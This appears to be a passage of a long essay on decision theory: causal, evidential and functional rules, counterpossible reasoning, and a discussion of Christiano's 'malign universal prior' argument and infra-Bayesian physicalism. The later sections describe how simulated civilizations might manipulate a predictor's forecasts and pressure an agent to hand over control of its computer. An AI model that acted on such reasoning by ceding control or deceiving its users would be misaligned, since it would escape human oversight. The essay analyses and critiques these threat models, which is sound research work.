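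Anna's original problem can easily be written as world programs. The 10-bit program S puts a prize in the box, and the 13-bit program C leaves it empty. Both also give people the dispositions that make them more or less likely to choose A. Each program then runs Anna's decision function once, in her head, and pays her accordingly. Nothing that happens when the box is filled depends on that function, so she uses the original weights for both outputs. As under the causal rule, A is worth 78.9 and B 88.9, so she chooses B. Her disposition may help explain why she has this decision function, but it doesn't depend on the function's output. *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory* describes the same restriction in a forerunner of the functional rule. The agent does not revise her beliefs about anything, physical or logical, that the output depends on, and recomputes only what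 follows from the output.

If the disposition gives people different decision functions, she can follow the treatment of the smoking lesion. Suppose 90% of people in S worlds have one function and 10% have another, with the percentages reversed in C worlds, and Anna can't tell which is hers. The first is hers with probability 0.81. If she is in fact running it, she finds that B is better by 0.81 × 10, or 8.1. If she is running the second, B is better by 1.9. She chooses B in either case. (The statistics about who chooses A must therefore come from people who don't follow the functional rule.)

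In the second version, both world programs run Anna's function an extra time before she chooses, on the same information she will have, and put the prize in the box only if the output is A. Suppose this extra step adds the same number of bits to both programs, so the odds are still eight to one. If the function outputs A, she finds the prize in both worlds and pays 10 for her choice. If it outputs B, the box is empty in both worlds.

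F(A) = 8/9 × 90 + 1/9 × 90 = 90

F(B) = 8/9 × 0 + 1/9 × 0 = 0

Anna now chooses A. A causal agent would still choose B, because the earlier computation is over by the time she acts. If q is her probability that the prize is in the box, A is worth 100q − 10 to her and B is worth 100q. An evidential agent chooses A in both versions.

| | Disposition only | Second computation of her function |
|---|---|---|
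| Causal rule | B (A is worth 78.9, B 88.9) | B (A is worth 100q − 10, B 100q) |
| Evidential rule | A (A is worth 88.6, B 47.1) | A (A is worth 90, B 0) |
| Functional rule | B (A is worth 78.9, B 88.9) | A (A is worth 90, B 0) |

So a functional agent takes account of some non-causal links and ignores others, and the strength of the correlation doesn't determine which ones it ignores. In the original problem, about 99% of the people who choose A find a prize, nearly as many as in the version with the extra computation.

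Anna may not know which version she is in. If she assigns probability s to the world programs running her function a second time, and 1 − s to their filling the box as in the original problem, then A is better than B by 90s − 10(1 − s), or 100s − 10. She should choose A whenever s is above 0.1, even if a second run is unlikely.

The lengths of the hypotheses drop out when both worlds contain the second computation, but they can affect the verdict when only one does. Suppose only the S program runs her function again and rewards the output A, while the C program always leaves the box empty. If w is the weight of S, then A is better than B by 100w − 10, which is 78.9 when w is 8/9. She would choose B only if S were more than about 3.17 bits longer than C. A functional agent uses these weights as a causal agent does, because her output changes only what happens in each world and not the world's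 weight.

Running Anna's function twice doesn't give a world program more weight, even though she could wonder whether she is the computation in her head or the one that decides about the box. Dai also argues that the number of copies of an agent doesn't matter where the outcomes she cares about are the same.

*ACDT* suggests how an agent might learn from experience which links to count. Like a causal agent, she removes the arrows that point to her act, but she then adds possible arrows from her act to everything else in the graph and keeps those that improve her predictions. After taking one box a few times and two boxes a few times in Newcomb's problem, she would learn that the forecast varies with her choice. She would also learn to cooperate with an identical copy, even if she could not express the idea that they were identical.

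With a long series of boxes, Anna could use this method to distinguish the two versions. She could vary her choices and see whether the prizes changed with them, as they would if each box depended on a computation of her decision but not if the prize depended only on whether S or C was true. But she has only one box, and nobody can draw repeated samples of whole worlds with different laws. *ACDT* acknowledges that an agent similarly can't test a link to somebody whose behaviour she never observes. She then needs prior beliefs about which graph is right, and experience can't supply them.

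### Supposing something impossible

If Anna's function in fact outputs A, then to calculate F(B) she has to suppose that it outputs B, which is logically impossible. Philosophers call a conditional that starts from an impossible supposition a counterpossible.

Huang and Wen (2026), in *Stratified Counterpossible Logic*, illustrate the difficulty with Thomas Hobbes, who tried to square the circle. It seems true that people would have been surprised if he had succeeded, and false that his success would have cured sick children in Afghanistan. On the standard theories of Stalnaker and Lewis, both conditionals are true, because he succeeds in no possible world, so no world could make either of them false. Some philosophers accept this result, a view called vacuism. A functional agent can't accept it, because it would then be true that if her function output B, the box would be empty, and also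 true that if her function output B, the box would be full. She would have no definite value for F(B).

The usual alternative is to add impossible worlds. The philosopher Daniel Nolan proposed that every possible world is closer to the actual one than any impossible world. This keeps impossible worlds from affecting ordinary reasoning, but it doesn't determine which impossible world is closest when one supposes something impossible. Huang and Wen distinguish impossible worlds where classical logic still holds from those where it fails. If gold has the atomic number 50 in a world of the first kind, one can still reason about whether it would be a metal. In worlds of the second kind, each sentence is true or false independently of the rest, so "p or q" can be false even though p is true.

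It isn't obvious how to classify a world with a false output. If the definition of Anna's function and all of arithmetic stay true there, the output B contradicts them, so logic fails in that world and nothing follows about the box. If Anna instead treats the false output like a false atomic number, she can go on reasoning, but somebody still has to specify which worlds her supposition picks out. In Huang and Wen's system, a "selection function" specifies them, and it is part of the model one starts from. So their logic can represent Anna's supposition, but she can't use it to discover whether the box would be empty.

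Schwarz raises three related worries. The first is that Anna could derive anything at all if she reasoned about a false output as mathematicians do in proofs by contradiction. A mathematician who supposes that there is a largest prime accepts whatever follows, including a contradiction, and then rejects the supposition. The second worry is that Anna's probabilities would be incoherent. She would presumably stay certain of elementary arithmetic, which may entail that the supposed output is false. If it does, she would be certain of some claims but not of everything they entail, which breaks the rules of probability.

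The third worry is how far the supposition reaches. The same function may also give an output for a different decision problem. Schwarz asks whether one may hold that output fixed while supposing that the function gives an output for the present problem that it does not actually give. If not, an agent may choose an act in the present problem because of the advantages of a different act in the other one.

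Yudkowsky and Soares anticipated the general complaint and called the difficulty technical rather than philosophical. They note that mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, although either the conjecture or its negation is probably contradictory. They add that a functional agent only has to answer questions such as how a predictor's forecast would change if her function had a different output, which people can already do to some extent. She doesn't need a theory of all impossible suppositions.

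The comparison with mathematicians is weaker than it looks. They don't know whether the twin prime conjecture is true, and anyone who proved it would stop treating its falsehood as a possibility. A functional agent, however, is supposed to evaluate B even if she is almost certain that her function outputs A. The point about limited questions is more persuasive. If Anna has a graph in which arrows run from her function's output to her act and to the prize, she can follow those arrows without deriving everything that a false sentence entails. Her small model can also be coherent if it contains no variables for the axioms of arithmetic. But her conclusion then depends entirely on the graph, and Yudkowsky and Soares have no general method for drawing it.

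They also considered a way of avoiding impossible suppositions. Anna could ask what would happen if she used a different decision function, since a person could decide differently without contradiction. But a predictor has modelled the function she actually uses. To keep the forecast in line with her act, she would have to suppose that everybody who models her actual function gets the output of the other one, which is also impossible.

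Schwarz suggests the simpler alternative of supposing "I am the kind of agent who chooses A in the present decision problem". Some possible agents do choose A, so this is an ordinary supposition. It gives the functional verdicts for both versions of Anna's box, provided she supposes that she was already that kind of agent when the world program computed her decision. But it would not always do so. If a program on the other side of the universe had arrived at her decision function independently, it would be the same even if she were a different kind of agent. Yudkowsky and Soares want her to count such a program, because it and she depend on the same function, just as two calculators of independent origin depend on the same sum.

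### Disputes about the verdicts

Schwarz would reject some of the functional rule's recommendations even if it came with a satisfactory account of impossible suppositions. Suppose somebody can avoid ruin by paying a blackmailer one dollar, once. The blackmailer is very good at predicting who will pay, and nobody else will hear what happened. A functional agent refuses, because blackmailers seldom approach people who would refuse. Schwarz calls the refusal insane, since the agent already faces a blackmailer and can no longer choose to avoid one.

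Yudkowsky and Soares accept this kind of verdict. In their example, paying costs $1,000 and exposure costs $1,000,000. If the blackmailer wrongly approaches 0.09% of the people who would refuse, those who would refuse lose $900 each on average. A functional agent therefore refuses, even when she has the letter and knows that the blackmailer has made a mistake. With an error rate above 0.1%, she would pay.

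In another of Schwarz's cases, a man knows that having children would make him miserable. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed the functional rule. If the rule's output were "no children", he would probably not exist, and he would rather be miserable than not exist. So he has children and lives a worse life than a causal agent would.

Some readers defended the functional rule in the comments on Schwarz's post. One argued that the situations where causal agents do better are impossible if predictors are perfect and rare if they are merely reliable. Schwarz replied that he had imperfect predictors in mind. He agreed that selfish functional agents often do better on average across a population, but didn't think this was the right test of a decision rule. He preferred to ask which rule does better in a given problem, however the agent came to face it, and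 admitted that he could not prove his test was right.

A second defence, from a user called dxu, is that somebody who reads a blackmail letter can't assume she is real. She might exist only in the blackmailer's reasoning about what she would do, and if she refuses, she probably exists only there. Schwarz answered that he was sure of being real and that nothing he did could make him merely hypothetical. His answer seems right if the blackmailer relies on a rough idea of people's characters, but it is less decisive if the blackmailer runs a detailed simulation, because the simulated person may have the same thoughts and be equally sure.

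### Conditioning on a mathematical fact

Some functional theorists hope to replace the impossible supposition with a conditional probability. Anna doesn't know what her function outputs until she has finished deliberating, so she could give both outputs some probability, as a mathematician might for an unproved conjecture. She would then value an act at

Σ P(h | f = a) u(a, h ; f = a)

This is an evidential version of the functional rule, with the function's output as the evidence. Dai's original theory already relies on such uncertainty, since the agent uses a "mathematical intuition" subroutine to form beliefs about how each world program would run. Dai left open how this subroutine could work.

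If the world programs compute Anna's decision a second time, the new formula again gives 90 for A and 0 for B. If they don't, the result depends on how well she knows her own function. If she knows its complete definition, she already has whatever evidence it provides about her disposition, and so about S and C. Learning the function's output would give her no further evidence about them, so she chooses B. If she doesn't know the definition, an output of A suggests that she has the sort of function that is common in S worlds, so she chooses A, like any other evidential agent.

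This is very close to the tickle defence, with knowledge of one's own decision function in place of a felt inclination. Dai's program can satisfy the condition because it can read its source code, but people can't read theirs. Dai's later post *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* lists this limitation among the open problems, along with how to define logical conditionals and counterfactuals so that they lead to reasonable decisions. Dai knew of no definitive solution to either.

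Anna also cannot condition on the output B if she proves, before she has finished comparing the acts, that her function outputs A, because B then has probability zero. Yudkowsky and Soares observe that nobody has a formal definition of conditional probability that works for false logical sentences, so they ask for a graph of logical dependence instead.

### Description lengths under a false supposition

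Whichever method Anna uses, she has to decide whether the description lengths of her hypotheses change with her function's output. If a hypothesis is a particular program, its weight depends on the length of the program's text. The S program is still 10 bits long if her function outputs B, although it may do something different when it runs. She can therefore keep the odds at eight to one in both versions of her problem.

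The calculation is harder if she weights a history of the world by its description length K, because K depends on what programs print. Suppose a 60-bit program runs her function and prints one long string if the output is A and a different string if it is B. If we suppose that the output is B, this program no longer prints the first string. But replacing the call to her function with the fixed answer "A" gives a program that prints the first string whatever the function outputs. The new program is at most slightly longer than the original and may well be shorter, so supposing that the output is B can hardly raise the first string's description length. This argument works only when one can find the call and replace it. If a program depends on her decision less directly, it is unclear how to make the replacement, or even how to recognize the dependence.

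Schwarz's alternative raises a different difficulty. If Anna supposes that she is another kind of agent, she supposes that the world contains a different decision function, and a program that includes that function may have a different length. Suppose that an agent who chooses B takes five more bits to describe than one who chooses A. If this makes both S and C five bits longer, the odds between them stay the same. But if an agent who chooses A follows naturally from the laws in S, while C needs an additional clause to describe her, the odds vary with the act. If Anna then uses the new odds, she is again treating her choice as evidence about which world she lives in. To keep the functional verdict, she has to fix the weights before she supposes anything about herself.

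How long an agent's decision function runs may also matter, not only its output. In *"UDT2" and "against UD+ASSA"*, Dai describes a predictor who simulates an agent for 10^100 steps and fills the box only if the simulation has chosen one box by then. The agent has 10^200 steps available, so if she deliberates for too long, she finds the box empty even if she takes only one. Dai tentatively suggests that the agent choose a program to turn into and how long to think before doing so. A functional agent who compares only the outputs A and B would leave out the choice of how long to think.

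## When an agent's output changes what a universal prior predicts

A universal machine has infinitely many programs, but a machine on which only three programs print anything is enough to show how somebody's choice can enter a simplicity prior. One program is 5 bits long. It simulates a small world where Anna lives, and prints a bit, 0 or 1, that she chooses. The other two are 6 bits long, and one prints 0 while the other prints 1. Anna's program has a weight of 1/32 and each of the others has 1/64, which makes 1/16 in total.

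| Anna's choice | Weight of programs that print 0 | Weight of programs that print 1 | Probability of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/64 | 3/64 | 0.75 |
| 0 | 3/64 | 1/64 | 0.25 |

The last column is the total weight of the programs that print 1, as a fraction of the weight of all the programs. The two rows differ only in what Anna's program prints, and each program has the same length in both.

Suppose Ben lives in a world with no causal connection to Anna's and uses this prior to predict a bit. If the prior gives 1 a higher probability than 0, he will do something that Anna values at 20 units. Anna loses 1 unit of value if she chooses 1 and nothing if she chooses 0, and she knows all of this.

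A causal Anna treats the sum as fixed and assigns probability q to 1 being the more probable bit. Choosing 1 is worth 20q − 1 and choosing 0 is worth 20q, so she chooses 0. As she becomes sure of that choice, q falls to zero and she expects nothing from Ben, but choosing 0 is still worth 1 more than choosing 1. An evidential Anna reasons that choosing 1 would prove that 1 is the more probable bit. She values choosing 1 at 19 and choosing 0 at nothing, so she chooses 1. A functional Anna gets the same figures, because one of the programs in Ben's sum computes her decision function. The case has the structure of Newcomb's problem, although Ben isn't trying to predict Anna and may not know that she exists.

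She may doubt that Ben's sum includes her program. If she gives a probability of s to its being included, and thinks her choice otherwise makes no difference to Ben, then choosing 1 is better under the evidential and functional rules when 20s is more than 1, which means when s is above 0.05.

How much the length of Anna's program matters depends on how Ben uses the forecast. If he only considers which bit is more probable, the length doesn't matter, because the other two programs are tied and even a 50-bit program would break the tie. If he instead acts with a probability equal to the forecast for 1, Anna's choice changes that probability by her program's share of the total weight. At 5 bits the share is 1/2, which is worth 10 units to her. At 9 bits it is 1/17, worth about 1.2, and she would still give up 1 unit for it. At 10 bits it is 1/33, worth about 0.6, so she would choose 0 under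 every rule. A different machine could easily make her program 5 bits longer, which would change the verdict.

### Influence on a real universal prior

In 2016 the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued that the inhabitants of simple worlds might have this kind of influence over a real universal prior, and might use it. Suppose Ben uses the prior to predict what a camera will show next, based on a long record of its data. He hopes that most of the weight will go to a program that simulates his own world and reads off the camera's data. The part of that program that specifies the world's laws and starting conditions may be short, but the part that locates the camera may be very long.

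Christiano's argument is that a rival program could do without those long instructions. It goes roughly as follows.

1. The universal prior penalizes the length of a program but not its running time, so a short program that simulates billions of years of history gets a large weight.
2. In some of these simulated worlds, intelligent life evolves. Its scientists may discover that their laws are simple, and conclude that short programs simulate them.
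3. Some of those programs also print bits, which they read from a particular place in the simulated world. Call such a place an output channel. The inhabitants can look for channels that are easy to describe and that they can control.
4. If they care about what happens in other worlds, they can look for people who use a universal prior to make important decisions. They can work out what such a person has observed and write the same data to their channels.
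5. The program that reads the channel then fits the person's data. When an important decision comes, the inhabitants can write a false continuation.

Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* restates the argument with an analogy from programming. In a modified version of Python, a programmer must type every character ten times in a row, except inside quotation marks. The shortest way to write nearly any program is then to put ordinary Python inside quotation marks and call the built-in function that runs it. The shortest way to predict what a person will type next may be just as roundabout. A program could simulate the person, the whole Earth or the whole universe, but it could also simulate a different universe whose inhabitants simulate ours.

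The rival program saves bits because its inhabitants find Ben themselves when they look for important decisions. This search is part of the simulated history, so it adds nothing to the program's length. Christiano illustrated the possible saving with invented numbers. If one output rule in 2^1000 reads a given camera, while one in 2^600 reads the most energetic events in the universe, inhabitants who can control those events start with a 400-bit advantage.

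Xu tries to estimate the length of the rival program using Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that follow a few simple rules. Xu guesses that the rules, a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life and a way of reading a cell might together take 16 bytes, and that a world with intelligent inhabitants would take between 10 and 1,000 bytes. Ben's data would contain at least a million bytes about his situation, so Xu thinks there is plenty of room for a rival. But the same million bytes are also available to the program that Ben hopes for. Only the difference in length between the two programs matters, and these figures don't show which is shorter.

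The inhabitants can also save bits by choosing their targets. Description length depends on the universal machine, so they can ignore anyone whose machine makes their world hard to describe. Xu guesses that this leaves between one world in a million and one in a billion, which saves 20 to 30 bits, and that ignoring all but the most important thousandth of decisions saves another ten. The choice of machine may matter even more if Ben is a planning agent such as AIXI. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, point out that a theorem limits the machine's effect on Solomonoff's predictions, but no counterpart is known for AIXI. They describe unlucky or adversarial choices of machine that make AIXI misbehave drastically.

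A program that predicts correctly and then stops doing so need not be longer than one that always predicts correctly. It would be longer if somebody had written the change into it, like the extra clause in the longer account of the charity's list. But here, as Xu explains, the inhabitants decide to deceive Ben during the simulation, and the program needs no additional text for that.

The usual guarantee for the universal prior doesn't rule out a single disastrous forecast either. If the program Ben hopes for is 1,000 bits long, his total loss can exceed that program's by at most 1,000 bits. That bound allows him to give one observation a probability of 2^-1000 and predict well on all the others. He will recover afterwards, but by then he may already have made the decision.

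### The cost of an improbable act

The inhabitants may have better uses for their resources than writing messages to other worlds. Christiano suggests that they could decide by lot, with a 1% chance of making the attempt. An n-bit program has weight 2^-n, the chance that coin flips spell it out, and later flips can settle chance events in the simulated world. If the inhabitants make the attempt in 1% of the resulting histories, those histories have 1% of the program's weight. This is the same reduction as making the program log₂ 100, or about 6.64, bits longer. An act with a probability of one in a million would be equivalent to adding about 20 bits.

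Whether a 6.64-bit penalty is small depends on the difference in length between the competing programs. If the inhabitants' program is 30 bits shorter than the one Ben hopes for, it starts with odds of about a billion to one in its favor, and the lottery reduces them only to about ten million to one. Anna has no such lead in the toy machine, so if she chose 1 with a probability of 1% and 0 otherwise, the forecast for 1 would rise only from 0.25 to 0.255.

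An evidential agent corrects for the improbability of her own acts, as Anna did with the two inks. Ben does not make this correction for Anna's acts. He adds up the weights of all the histories that fit his data, and a history in which she does something improbable adds less to the total.

A lottery could also give civilizations with opposing aims a reason to try, even if they would otherwise expect their influences to cancel out. Xu argues that a hundred equally influential civilizations could each make the attempt with a 1% probability. Each would then expect a hundredth of the possible gain, with a penalty of 6.64 bits, and might find that worthwhile.

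The researcher Michael Cohen objects that agents with goals don't behave like this. Suppose one slot machine always pays 0.9 and another pays 1 or nothing with equal probability. A sensible player doesn't toss a coin to decide whether to believe that the second machine will pay. Similarly, if influence on other worlds makes up 1% of what a civilization values, there isn't necessarily a 1% chance that the civilization will pursue only that influence. Christiano replies that a lottery is only one of the inhabitants' possible strategies, and that they would use a better one if they had it. This is a fair answer if they want the influence, but it gives no reason to think that they do.

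### Whether the inhabitants can know what they print

Cohen's main objection is that the inhabitants could not know how their behaviour affects the output. If a machine runs the simulation on work tapes and writes to a separate output tape that it never reads, nothing on the output tape affects the simulated world, so nobody in that world can observe it. For every program that prints 1 in some circumstance, an equally long program prints 0 instead. In Cohen's example, a machine has 80 output instructions, each of which could be to print 0, print 1 or do nothing. The inhabitants would have to treat all 3^80 combinations as equally likely.

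A small change to the toy machine shows how much this matters. We replace Anna's 5-bit program with two 6-bit programs that both simulate her world, one printing her bit and the other printing the opposite bit. Whatever she chooses, one program prints 0 and the other prints 1, so the forecast stays at 0.5. She gains nothing by choosing 1, so she chooses 0 under all three rules.

Christiano replies that Ben already has data when he asks for a forecast. Suppose he has seen 01 and wants to know the next bit. One ordinary 6-bit program prints 010 and another prints 011. Anna knows what Ben has seen, and writes 011. The program that copies her prints 011. The program that reverses her prints 100, which doesn't fit Ben's data, so he rules it out. Two of the three remaining programs predict 1, so Ben gives 1 a probability of 2/3. If she had written 010, he would give it 1/3. Anna can now influence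 Ben's forecast without knowing the output rule, because his data eliminate the programs that reverse what she writes.

Anna also needs the channel to stay silent until she can control it. Cohen points out that most simple programs would begin printing long before life appeared, and that their early output would not match Ben's data. Christiano and Xu answer that this is no special disadvantage, because a program that reads Ben's camera must also wait until somebody has built the camera. Xu adds that an instruction to start at an extremely late time can be short, since many enormous numbers have short descriptions.

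These replies seem to defeat the claim that control is impossible. The remaining disagreement is about how many bits control requires. Cohen compares the inhabitants with a program that favours important predictions directly. Like the inhabitants, this program would look for data that people use to make important decisions, but it would contain nobody with a reason to deceive Ben. Cohen's rough estimates are as follows.

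| What the program has to include | Bits |
|---|---|
| Intelligent life with goals appears | 18 |
| The output has not yet begun | 18 |
| The inhabitants guess which channel they control | 40 |
| They decide to copy data behind important decisions | 15 |
| They later write something false | 5 |
| Total | 96 |
| The program that favours important predictions directly | 30 |

On these numbers the inhabitants have about 2^-66 of the weight of the direct program, so Ben can ignore them. Christiano thinks they have far more weight than the direct program, because a program would need more bits to define an important prediction than to read something that an advanced civilization could control. Cohen's ranges were wide (such as 18 to 150 bits for guessing the channel), and nobody knows how to measure these quantities. An error of a few dozen bits could reverse the result, so we can't tell from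 these estimates which has more weight.

### Whether anybody can use the prior at all

Another objection is that no computer can calculate the universal prior. The inhabitants of a computable world can't work out exactly what it predicts, and no other computable world contains a Ben who uses it exactly. A real Ben would use an approximation, and practical approximations limit running time or penalize it. A program that simulates a whole civilization to print a few bits is extremely slow, so it would get little or no weight.

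Self-reference is also a problem. To see how Ben will respond, Anna's civilization might simulate him while he runs programs that simulate Anna's civilization. Each simulation runs more slowly than the world that contains it, because that world also contains other things. Anna would therefore never see her next choice in the simulation before making it.

Defenders of the argument reply that influence doesn't require a complete simulation. One of ten experts advising a government can guess which signs of competence the officials will trust without building a copy of the government. Similarly, the inhabitants might reason in general terms about who uses priors of this kind and what they are likely to have observed. That is plausible, but it doesn't show that the conclusion still holds under a good approximation, because small departures from an ideal can sometimes make a large difference, especially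 where a system has to predict itself.

The toy machine illustrates this. Suppose Anna can look up the forecast before she chooses. If she chooses 1 with probability p, the forecast for 1 is 0.25 + 0.5p. If she ignores the forecast and always chooses 1, the forecast must be 0.75. If she always chooses whichever bit the forecast makes less probable, the only consistent forecast is 0.5, with Anna choosing at random. If she always chooses the more probable bit, forecasts of 0.25 and 0.75 are both consistent, and nothing in the set-up determines which she will find. Of these three cases, her influence on Ben is clear only in the first, where she ignores the forecast.

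A time limit would protect Ben from slow simulated civilizations, but not from every harmful program. In the comments on Wyeth's *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, one reader suggests a predictor that considers only programs up to a certain length and running time. It would make few more mistakes than any efficient program within those limits. Another reader answers that such limits would usually exclude our own universe, because simulating it takes an enormous amount of computation. The best remaining programs would then be methods of prediction rather than descriptions of the world, and such a method might have goals of its own.

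### Wyeth's partial change of mind

Wyeth used to reject Christiano's argument. He reasoned that if the universal prior is the right way to form beliefs, and it gives a high probability to being in somebody's simulation, then Ben ought to believe that he may be in one. On this view, Ben would be responding properly to his evidence, and nobody would be attacking him.

Wyeth now thinks this overlooks information that the universal prior lacks. Anyone who makes predictions about our universe is part of it and has to run on a brain or a computer. Under the prior, Ben's data might as well have come from inside a star or a cloud of dust, so a program needs extra bits to specify that they come from a camera attached to a thinking being. A civilization that wants to influence decisions only looks at thinking beings, so its program doesn't need most of those bits. Wyeth considers it inappropriate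 that the prior in effect treats running inside a robot as improbable, and compares the argument to the claim that a thinking being is so improbable that another thinking being must have created the world for its sake.

Wei Dai had put a similar case to Wyeth in terms of description length. Suppose that Ben's world and the civilization's world have the same laws but different starting conditions, and that the civilization has built physical replicas of Ben's planet. The two descriptions then have lengths of

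K(laws) + K(start of Ben's world) + K(pointer to Ben's planet)

K(laws) + K(start of the other world) + K(pointer to a replica)

where the starting conditions are described given the laws. The civilization and its technology develop from those conditions and add no further length, so Dai expects the totals to be close. If the civilization runs a trillion replicas and each has about the same weight as the original, the replicas dominate Ben's forecast. That last step is doubtful, because it takes about 40 bits to pick one of a trillion replicas by number. Each would then have about a trillionth of the weight that a single replica would have had, and together they would count for no more than one.

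The replicas' combined weight should also fall over time, which would help Ben. Wyeth notes that a complete account of a replica has to specify the moment when the civilization interferes. Every important moment that passes without interference is evidence against some of these accounts, and moments with short descriptions must eventually become rare, though this may happen very slowly. Dai adds that the civilization could stop each replica after interfering and use the computing power to start another from an untouched copy of Ben's history, so the combined weight need not fall.

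Wyeth concludes that the argument has no obvious logical flaw but depends on many conditions. The civilization's world has to be simple, and life has to evolve there fairly early, since a pointer to a very late time may be too long. The inhabitants need enormous computing power, and they have to care a great deal about worlds they can never reach, which Wyeth suspects is a philosophical mistake. They may also need to coordinate with other civilizations that they can't fully predict, and Ben has to be able to reason about all of them. Wyeth guesses that the universal prior probably isn't harmful in practice.

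### Whether a causal reasoner would try

Wyeth's list omits the inhabitants' decision rule, but the toy machine shows that this rule matters. If Anna lives in a causally separate world and follows the causal rule, she should choose 0, however much she cares about what Ben does. If everyone in every simple world reasoned as she does, nobody would give anything up to influence a universal prior.

That should not reassure Ben much, because his prior includes worlds whose inhabitants follow other rules. If only one comparable civilization in a hundred follows a rule that recommends the attempt, the combined weight of those that do is 6.64 bits lower than if all of them did. That is a small reduction if they start with a 30-bit lead.

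Even a causal Anna might make the attempt if she thinks that Ben's computer is running her program. Ben's machine would then contain a physical copy of her world, so the two worlds would be causally connected. Her choice would cause the program to print a bit, which would change the forecast and therefore what Ben does. This effect on the forecast would be an ordinary causal consequence, like the effect of her act on the disk she filled with zeros. If r is her probability of being inside his computation, and she thinks her choice has no effect on him otherwise, choosing 1 is better by 20r − 1 under the causal rule, so she chooses it if r is above 0.05.

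The causal and functional rules still give different answers in some versions of this case. Suppose Ben guards against hardware errors by running every program three times and accepting the majority result. Anna is certain that she is in one of the three runs. A causal Anna holds the other two runs fixed. They are copies of one deterministic program, so they agree with each other, and her own bit can't change the majority. She chooses 0, and so do the other two copies. A functional Anna sets the output of all three runs and chooses 1. If Ben ran the program only once, both would choose 1.

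The causal route also depends on how Ben makes his forecast. If he uses an abstract proof to work out what Anna's program prints, without simulating her in any detail, his computation may not contain a person, and then the causal route disappears. The logical dependence remains, because a correct proof would have reached a different conclusion if her decision function had given a different output.

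### Whether a causal reasoner could be influenced

If Ben only makes forecasts, his own decision rule makes no difference. His prior gives the same forecast whether he would take one box or two in Newcomb's problem. Even if he refuses to influence other people acausally, his prior can still contain worlds whose inhabitants try to influence him.

Now suppose Ben has to act, and after updating on his data he assigns probability t to being in a simulation. Its makers want him to hand over control of his computer. If he is in the simulation, they will punish him with a loss of 1,000 units for refusing, and he will lose nothing by complying. If he isn't, he will lose 50 units by complying and nothing by refusing. Under the causal rule, refusing has an expected value of −1,000t and complying has one of −50(1 − t), so he complies if t is above 1/21, or about 4.8%. He uses no acausal reasoning, because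 he holds t fixed, as the causal rule requires, and within the simulation his refusal would cause the punishment.

Some comments on Wyeth's post suggest that the decision rule is at fault. A civilization has no reason to simulate Ben unless it expects him to give in. If his decision function outputs "refuse", a civilization that predicts accurately will foresee that and won't run the simulation. A functional Ben therefore loses nothing by refusing, but he would lose 50 by complying if he is in the ordinary world. He refuses, just as the functional agent refuses to pay a blackmailer.

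Another commenter replies that no decision rule can protect an agent from its own beliefs, because any rule needs a model of the situation. Ben may find that his prior now predicts disaster after most of his available acts, with nothing to show him that hostile strangers wrote some of his hypotheses.

Both comments have a point, but about different cases. The functional rule helps if Ben's hypotheses describe the civilization's reasons, since he can then see that the simulation depends on his decision. It doesn't help if the hypotheses only give him numbers for what will follow each act, or if the civilization has committed to punishing him whatever it foresees. In those cases the functional and causal rules give the same answer for the same t.

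Experience may not correct Ben either. The mathematician Vanessa Kosoy agreed in an interview with Filan, *14 - Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, that predictions about acts an agent never takes can't turn out false. A single false promise can also persuade him to do something irreversible, such as replacing himself with another program.

### Infra-Bayesian physicalism

Kosoy and Alexander Appel have proposed a theory, infra-Bayesian physicalism, that would change the prior itself. Kosoy traces the problem to what she calls bridge rules, the instructions that translate a description of the world into one observer's data. The laws of physics aren't enough to predict what Ben's camera will show, so under a universal prior over his observations, each hypothesis also has to include bridge rules, which may be far longer than the laws. A hypothesis in which another civilization writes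 his data to a place that is simple to describe needs much shorter rules. As Kosoy told Filan, if its rules were a hundred bits shorter, that hypothesis would be 2^100 times more probable.

Her towel example shows how odd a prior over observations can be. Suppose somebody throws a towel over Ben's camera, so that every pixel turns black. The hypothesis "ordinary physics holds until every pixel is black, and then a constant of nature changes" is only slightly longer than ordinary physics, because "every pixel is black" is a short description of the data. But the same event is extremely complicated to describe in terms of particles and fields, and no physicist would expect it to affect the laws of nature. An agent that covers its own camera can bring about the condition under which this hypothesis predicts something strange, although it can't make the hypothesis shorter.

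In the new theory, a hypothesis is a joint belief about the physical state of the world and the outputs of programs, and it doesn't refer to any observer. An agent that knows its own source code then asks whether the world runs that code, and on what inputs. Roughly, a world runs a program if it would look different if the program had a different output. Suppose Ben wants to know whether a hypothesis predicts that he will see a red room. He compares how the physical world would be if his program, given "red room" as input, output "raise the left hand" with how it would be if the program output "raise the right hand". If the two would differ, somebody in the world is running his program on that input, so the hypothesis predicts that he will see a red room. If they would be the same, he can't conclude that the world contains him in a red room. If they partly overlap, the amount of overlap gives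 a probability that the world runs the program.

The test makes sense only if Ben is uncertain what his program will output. Kosoy and Appel represent this uncertainty with a set of probability distributions, and their agent chooses the act whose worst expected value across the set is highest. To suppose that a program outputs 0, the agent discards every distribution that gives some probability to another output. This is one proposed way to make the logical suppositions that the functional rule needs, and Kosoy says that in problems like Newcomb's it leads to more or less the same behaviour as functional decision theory.

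An example with invented numbers illustrates the effect on Christiano's argument. Suppose that Ben's world and the rival world each take 400 bits to describe, that finding Ben's camera takes another 150 bits, and that reading the rival world's channel takes another 50. Under a universal prior over Ben's data, the totals are 550 bits for Ben's world and 450 for the rival, so the rival gets 2^100 times as much weight. The physicalist prior leaves out the instructions for finding the data, so both totals are 400 bits and the two worlds get equal weight.

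The inhabitants of the rival world also lose their easiest way to influence Ben. In the toy machine, Anna only has to print a bit. Under the physicalist theory, a world that prints the right bits counts as a world that Ben might be in only if it runs his program, so her civilization would have to simulate him. A trillion simulations would help no more than one, because all that matters in the theory is whether a world runs Ben's program on a given input, not how many copies it runs. Kosoy argues that nobody can say how many copies there are when, for example, one computer calculates every byte twice to guard against errors.

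The theory does not exclude simulation. If the rival world took 380 bits to describe and actually ran Ben's program on the inputs he has received, its prior weight would still be about a million times that of his own world. Kosoy conjectures, but has not proved, that physicalist agents in the same universe would come to agree, since none of them gives a special place to its own point of view. If she is right, and Ben concluded that he was in a simulation, a human observer with the same evidence should reach the same conclusion.

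The theory also restricts what an agent can value. In the theory's present form, an agent can never consider a world that runs more programs worse than one that runs fewer, if the programs give the same outputs. This makes the destruction of the universe the worst possible outcome, although many people can imagine lives worse than no life at all. Kosoy acknowledges that this is strange and knows of no fully satisfactory way around it.

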